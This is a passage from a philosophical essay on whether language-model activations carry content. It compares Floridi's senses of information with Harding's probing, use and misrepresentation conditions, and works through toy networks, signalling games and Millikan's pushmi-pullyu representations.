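Not everyone thinks the third condition belongs on the list. Chalmers treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a test for theories of content and doubts that it helps determine what a state represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as conditions for a state to count as a belief, and finds Harding's third condition redundant for that purpose. Even if both are right, the experiment is worth running because it focuses on cases where the state and the facts may disagree.

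### Looking for a mistake

Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 sentences like the one about the man and the children, all with singular subjects, and a probe that reads the subject's number from the model's activations. A test for misrepresentation could go as follows:

1. Find the sentences where the state and the fact disagree. Say the probe reads "plural" in 50 of the 1,000, perhaps because a plural noun comes just before the gap.
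2. See which verb the model prefers in those 50. If it chooses the plural verb in 45 of them, but in only 10 of the other 950, its behaviour follows the state and not the fact.
3. In those 45 sentences, move the activation until the probe reads "singular", and check whether the model changes to the singular verb.
4. Make equally large changes in random directions, which should leave most of the wrong verbs in place.

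If the model had chosen the singular verb in nearly all 50 cases, the most likely explanation would be that only the probe was wrong. Step 3 is needed because the nearby plural noun might cause errors in the probe and the model separately, much as the fuel level controlled both the gauge's needle and the unconnected cut-off switch.

A positive result solves the disjunction problem only when combined with facts about the task. The result alone is compatible with the state representing "a plural subject, or a singular one with a misleading noun nearby", in which case it was right in all 45 cases. The task counts against this reading because English verbs agree with their subjects, so a state that lumps these cases together leads to wrong verbs.

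### Does training give activations a job?

Harding stipulates the task. If activations have content whether or not anyone interprets them, something other than stipulation must determine the task, and training is the obvious candidate.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus makes many people doubt that training on text could be enough to make an internal state about something. The octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the English messages and eventually starts answering them. It has never come across a coconut, so when it uses the word "coconut", its messages seem to be about coconuts only to the people who read them.

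Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state has content only if it carries information about the world and some process selected it because it carries that information. They argue that a model trained only on text can meet both conditions. Text carries such information because its writers live in the world. In a later post on the paper, they add that people rely on indirect links too, since most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only from books and other people.

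The selection comes mainly from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Fine-tuning that rewards accurate answers tends to keep the states that help produce them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. They make a more tentative case for text prediction alone, chiefly in closed domains such as board games, where tracking the board (as Othello-GPT does) helps predict the next move. On their account, adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

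A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objects that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents, say, a temperature, because they don't claim that having content involves having a mind. Chalmers finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the harder question of whether language models could succeed just as well without any such connection to the world.

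*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines a version of that question. A structural correspondence exists when relations among internal states mirror relations among other things, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. Researchers have found that models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. But such matches are easy to come by. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy.

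Williams therefore requires that later processing respond to the internal relations, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the ones outside it. An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provides some evidence for the first requirement. They took a vector from a model that was naming Poland's capital and added it while the model processed other countries. The vector often pushed the model towards the capital of the country it was processing, though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

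Success is harder to define because it depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams argues that training on text alone sets the second task, because it would never penalise a likely but false continuation. Fine-tuning on people's ratings can set the first, since raters reward answers partly for being true.

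That last step faces a new version of the disjunction problem. Raters reward answers they believe to be true, and raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw". "True" and "convincing to raters" coincide in most of the training data, so someone has to explain why training selected for one and not the other. Checking answers against the world, for instance by running the code a model writes, would make the case that training selected for truth much stronger.

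Even when the task is clear, a model could perform it by tracking word statistics rather than facts about the world. Williams proposes an experiment to test which one a model tracks, using cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", although Canberra is the capital. Researchers would adjust the model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improved its performance more.

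An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 comes close. They changed models' activations for city names so that a probe read coordinates further from the cities' true ones, and the models became clearly worse at naming the country. Changing the activations so that the probe read coordinates closer to the true ones helped only slightly. But they didn't test the rival explanation based on word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models were trained only to predict text.

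### How much does a claim need to show?

Landau and Keren accept the loose use of "representation" in machine learning but dispute a stronger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that as models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that two models can be alike in this way even if nothing determines what their activations are about. They add that Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that much of this likeness disappeared after correcting for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

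For claims that strong, Landau and Keren recommend studying models as they perform particular tasks. Researchers should identify which internal states carry the content, show how those states contribute to success and failure, and trace which later parts of the model use them. This approach fits Millikan's and Shea's theories well, and interpretability researchers can already do most of it with the interventions they use.

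Baker and colleagues are more permissive, since they let the research question decide which of their three levels applies. Someone asking whether a brain-computer interface could read an intended movement needs to show only that the information is usable, while someone explaining why a particular error occurred needs to show that the system uses it. Baker and colleagues also caution that evidence of use may not settle what a state represents. Biologists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small moving dark spots and drives the frog's attempts to catch prey, but they still disagree about what it represents.

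## Can Floridi's senses separate content from functional role?

Floridi's four senses of information don't separate content from functional role, because none of them means functional role. The nearest is information "for" something, but Floridi uses that sense for instructions, which also have content. The scheme works better if we split "for" into being an instruction and having an effect, and extend "about" to false content. Even then, some theories of content make a complete separation impossible.

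### Manuals that nobody opens

Floridi's archived entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls instructional information a type of semantic content and says that instructions must be at least potentially meaningful. Descriptions and instructions are therefore both content, and either can affect what happens or fail to:

| | Has an effect | Has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A fuel gauge wired to the engine's cut-off switch | A fuel gauge with no such wire, which nobody reads |
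| Instruction | A car manual that the driver follows | The same manual, unopened in the glove compartment |

The table's rows separate information "about" something from information "for" something, while an intervention tests the difference between the columns. Some things have effects without being either kind of content, such as a loose wire that stops the engine at random. So if intervening on an activation changes the output, that doesn't show the activation is an instruction.

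Floridi's treatment of genes is the best defence of the scheme. He regards them as instructions that work in a cell without having meanings or truth values, and an activation might be an instruction in the same way. This brings "for" much closer to functional role, but a gene that a cell never reads would presumably still be an instruction, like the unopened manual.

Krebs (2011), in *Philosophy of Information and Pragmatistic Understanding of Information*, warns that using one word for so many concepts invites invalid inferences between disciplines. But Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information*, thinks cognitive scientists can call data, signals and representations "information" without confusion, just as shoppers can find tomatoes among the vegetables although tomatoes are fruit. Krebs's worry seems better founded for activations. It is easy to go from "a probe finds the information"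 to "the model has the information" to "the model knows", as Ding and Zhang did in their phrase about the hidden state.

### The hen's food call

A grocery list can be instructions for what to buy or a record of what the shopper has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the bag is wrong in the first case and the list in the second. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, takes this example from Elizabeth Anscombe and argues that some representations serve both functions at once.

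Her simplest case is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks over, so it directs them to come and eat. Coming over gets them fed only if food is there, so the call also has a second content, which describes where the food is.

Millikan considers pushmi-pullyu representations such as the call more primitive than either pure descriptions or pure instructions, and she doesn't think the call is a description with an instruction attached. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, which takes some ability to make inferences. The chicks don't need that ability, because the call leads straight to action.

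The toy network's first unit copies the input a, and the output y copies the unit, with nothing like an inference in between. We could read a value of 1 as "a is 1" or as "output 1", and on Millikan's account the value could mean both.

Floridi can accept this, since his definitions allow one thing to be information in two senses. His driver reads the flashing light both as a fact and as an instruction. In his encyclopedia entry, he says that a single act can also combine the two kinds, such as naming a ship or declaring the type of a variable in a program. But if an activation can be both, the labels "about" and "for" can't sort activations into two groups without a test for when one reading fits better.

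### Announcing the visitor or giving orders

Some philosophers have looked for such a test in signalling games. In the simplest game, a sender sees which of two situations holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two actions, and both players score if the action suits the situation. This game doesn't distinguish descriptions from instructions. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* points out that the signals that evolve in it seem to be hybrids of the two.

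In 2011 Kevin Zollman changed the game by adding a second receiver, as Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, explains. The two receivers have to take different actions. Suppose a visitor is equally likely to arrive at the north or the south door of a house. Ann should go to the visitor's door and Ben to the other one, but only a lookout can see the visitor. The lookout could use either of two systems:

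- The lookout shouts the visitor's door to both of them. Ann goes to that door, and Ben goes to the other.
- The lookout tells each of them separately which door to go to.

In the first system, the word "north" gives 1 bit of information about where the visitor is, but none about what the hearer will do unless we know whether the hearer is Ann or Ben. In the second system, "north" gives 1 bit about what the hearer will do, but none about where the visitor is unless we know who the hearer is. Zollman counts a signal as descriptive if it carries perfect information about the situation but not about the action, and as directive if the reverse is true.

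The toy network's first unit fits neither definition, because it carries perfect information about both a and y.

In his 2018 book, Nicholas Shea uses a different test, based on how a state helps explain a system's success. The state is descriptive if success depends on some condition already holding, and directive if success depends on the state bringing the condition about. Both explanations seem to apply to the first unit, which fits the pushmi-pullyu reading.

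### A second use for the same unit

Millikan suggests that bees may have an inner map on which they mark where nectar is. She would count the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation if a bee only uses it to fly to the nectar. If the bee also used the mark for other purposes, we would have some reason to treat the mark as a description.

We can give the first unit in the toy network a second use. Let c be a new input that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of a. A new output, z, is 1 when the first unit and c match and 0 when they differ. The first unit still copies a, and y still copies the first unit.

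| First unit | c | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Output 1" is no longer an adequate reading, because z can be 0 when the unit is 1. The unit carries 1 bit about a and 1 bit about y, but 0 bits about z. The two outputs together have 2 bits of entropy, and the unit accounts for only 1 of those bits. The unit therefore carries perfect information about a but not about what the network does, which makes it descriptive by Zollman's test.

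Floridi allows conditional instructions, so someone could still read a value of 1 as a longer instruction, "set y to 1 and make z the same as c". But that instruction needs another clause for every consumer we add, while "a is 1" stays the same.

Treating the unit as a description of a also explains errors more simply. Suppose the network should report a in y and whether a and c match in z. If the unit miscopies a 0 as a 1, both outputs are wrong whatever c is, and one false description explains both mistakes. If we treat the unit as an instruction, both consumers followed it correctly, and we still have to mention a to explain why the outputs are wrong.

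An experimenter who always kept c at 1 would miss the difference. Changing the unit from 0 to 1 would change both outputs from 0 to 1, just as "output 1" predicts. With c at 0, the same change would turn z from 1 to 0.

In Chen's own game, the receiver sometimes has to combine the signal with information only it can see, much as z does. Each signal has two parts. In the tidiest outcome, one part specifies the situation, and the other marks whether the receiver can act on that alone or also needs the extra information. Chen treats the first kind of marker as imperative and the second as indicative, though he accepts that the imperative marker could simply describe a situation in which the extra information doesn't matter.

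In about two-thirds of the simulations where the players learned to coordinate perfectly, the signals worked as wholes, but at least one part didn't track any single feature of the situation. A direction in a language model could similarly contribute to good answers without having descriptive or directive content of its own.

### The photocell and the slave boy

On Floridi's account, an activation is not about a property merely because it correlates with the property and the network uses it. In terms of the four senses, combining "as" and "for" is not enough for "about", because a sunflower and a photocell make practical use of environmental information without any meaning. Environmental information is always information for some observer, but treating the network itself as that observer doesn't supply meaning either.

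The phrase "uses information" is part of the trouble. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman points out that information can't literally be used, because it has no causal powers. The activation is what affects the network's behaviour. Saying that a network uses information about a property means that its behaviour depends on the activation in a way that fits the activation's link to the property.

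Unlike Floridi, Yetman thinks that information and the right kind of use are enough for representation. The state must carry information about a property that the system can exploit, exploiting that information must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the state must help cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. If a photocell turns on a street lamp whenever a leaf covers it, its behaviour isn't very robust, so Yetman could deny, without adding another condition, that the photocell represents night.

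In a 2010 article, Floridi answers the philosopher Fred Adams, who had argued that a teacher can cause a system to acquire the meaning of a symbol. Floridi replies that causing a system to behave as if it had the meaning doesn't guarantee that it has it. He compares this to Plato's story in which Socrates questions a slave boy until the boy reaches a theorem about squares. Floridi doubts that the boy understands the theorem, because Socrates already knew it and steered him towards it.

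A chatbot fine-tuned on people's ratings is in a similar position, with the raters in the role of Socrates, so Floridi would probably not accept Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that such training can give internal states content. But he allows that teaching can give a symbol meaning for a dog or a person, because they are "potentially semantic" systems. Without an independent way to tell which systems are potentially semantic, his argument can't settle whether a language model is one.

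Even if Floridi's reason is disputable, his scheme is right not to add "as" and "for" together. The toy network's first unit showed why in the case where a and b usually agreed.

### Room for mistakes

Floridi's notion of semantic content suits what activations represent, because semantic content can be false, whereas he requires information about the world to be true.

Fred Dretske's definition of information is stricter still. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a state carries the information that something is so, on this definition, only if the probability that it is so is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. In the version of the toy network whose first unit copies a incorrectly 5 percent of the time, the probability that a is 1 when the unit is 1 is only 0.95. The unit therefore doesn't carry the information that a is 1, even when it is right, unless we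 count accurate copying among the background conditions.

Entropy-based measures avoid this result, giving the unit 0.714 bits of information about a. Dretske can also say that the unit represents a without carrying information about it on every occasion, because in his theory representation depends on what a state has the function of indicating. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* links such information-based theories to probing, which measures the kind of relation those theories rely on.

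Floridi defends his requirement that information be true with an everyday example. Someone who asks when the supermarket is open doesn't need to add that the answer should be true, and can complain of having received no information if the shop is closed when they get there. He is willing to call his notion "premium" semantic information and let other people use "information" more loosely.

Floridi's account of how a driver comes to say "the battery is flat" is more awkward for anyone applying his scheme to activations. The process starts with light from the dashboard, passes through the driver's eyes and nervous system, and ends in a sentence. Floridi says that truth and falsehood play no role in much of this process. An activation also sits partway through such a process, between the input text and the answer. Replacing "semantic information" with "semantic content" allows for false activations,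 but it doesn't show that an activation is the kind of thing that can be false.

### If role determines content

The scheme faces a deeper difficulty if content depends on functional role. Millikan writes that "there is no such thing as content without mood or attitude". She derives a representation's content from how it is supposed to guide whatever uses it. If she is right, we can't treat what an activation is about and what it is for as wholly separate questions.

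But one thing can depend on another without being the same thing. A ten-pound note has its value because people accept such notes as payment, yet a particular note may stay in a drawer for years. On Millikan's account, too, a state can have a function it rarely performs. Her example is the eyeblink reflex, which is there to keep things out of the eye, though many blinks keep nothing out. An activation could therefore have content because of what similar activations did during training, and still have no effect in the run a researcher is studying. An intervention measures only the activation's effect in that run.

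This reply doesn't work for theories that tie content to a state's current role. Under those theories, the toy network's unused second unit has no content, whereas under a simple information-based theory it represents b. But defenders of both views would agree about the result of every experiment on the unit.

Even if content and role can't be fully separated, researchers can separately report what a probe predicts, what an intervention changes and what training rewarded, without first choosing a theory of content.

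### Which inputs, and which probes?

Levels of abstraction are the best defence against the objection that Floridi's senses of information are too vague to apply, because they require anyone who makes a claim about an activation to specify which variables, inputs and probes the claim is about.

The toy network shows how much this matters. Without changing its wiring, we can change how much information the first unit carries about b just by choosing different inputs:

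| How often a and b agree | Information about b in the first unit |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit |
| 90 percent of the time | 0.531 bits |
| 50 percent of the time | 0 bits |

The choice of probe can matter just as much, since an activation can hold a full bit of information about b that a linear softmax probe can't extract. Claims about how the network uses a unit also depend on the inputs, because how changing the first unit affects z depends on c.

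The answers are still objective. Floridi insists that levels of abstraction are more than ways of interpreting a system, because they determine what access we have to it. Once we have chosen the inputs and the probe, the network determines the result, such as the 0.531 bits in the table.

This defence's weakness is that it doesn't specify which level to choose. A researcher with enough freedom to choose the inputs and the probe could find information about almost anything in almost any activation. And a researcher who recorded b but not a couldn't tell from the data that a variable was missing.

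Harding, who uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers, has a partial answer. These probes should usually be linear, and a probe shouldn't count if a smaller one of the same type does at least as well. But Harding calls these constraints defeasible and leaves open exactly which probes qualify.

### Compared with Harding's conditions

Harding's three conditions cover much of the same ground as the four senses, but neither list contains the other:

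| Question about an activation | Floridi's senses | Harding's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have structure, apart from any label? | "In" | Not covered |
| Does it correlate with a property? | "As", for some observer | Information, for a successful probe |
| Does the network use that information? | Not covered, because "for" means instruction | Use |
| Does it tell the network what to do? | "For" | Not covered |
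| Can it be wrong about the property? | "About", if this means semantic content | Misrepresentation, relative to a task |

The scheme's most useful addition is a category for instructions. Harding doesn't separate them from descriptions, and Yetman deliberately covers only descriptions. The distinction matters because an instruction could pass Harding's tests. Suppose an activation amounts to the instruction "answer 'True'" and usually occurs when a statement is true. A probe could use it to predict truth, and removing it could make the model's answers worse. When the model wrongly answered "False", strengthening the activation would correct the answer. A researcher might then conclude that the activation represents the statement as true, when it only pushes the model towards a word. The same doubt applies to the features that pushed Gemma towards "True".

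Harding's conditions connect information with use better than Floridi's four senses do, because they require the network to use the same information that the probe finds. The four senses don't require this, so someone could correctly apply both "as" and "for" to a state and still wrongly conclude that the network uses what the probe found. Harding's conditions also come with experiments, whereas Floridi wasn't proposing tests for neural networks.

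Harding makes representation relative to a task, partly to avoid having to explain what gives activations content independently of human interpretation. Yetman objects that this makes representations explain too little. A map of Toronto helps someone get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it also helps with any other journey in the city. The extended toy network supports this objection. If we study y and z as separate tasks, we get two claims about the first unit and miss the best reason to call it a description, which is that "a is 1" explains its role in both tasks. To tell descriptions from instructions, researchers would need to test the same activation on several tasks that call for different responses, and neither Floridi's senses nor Harding's conditions require such a test.
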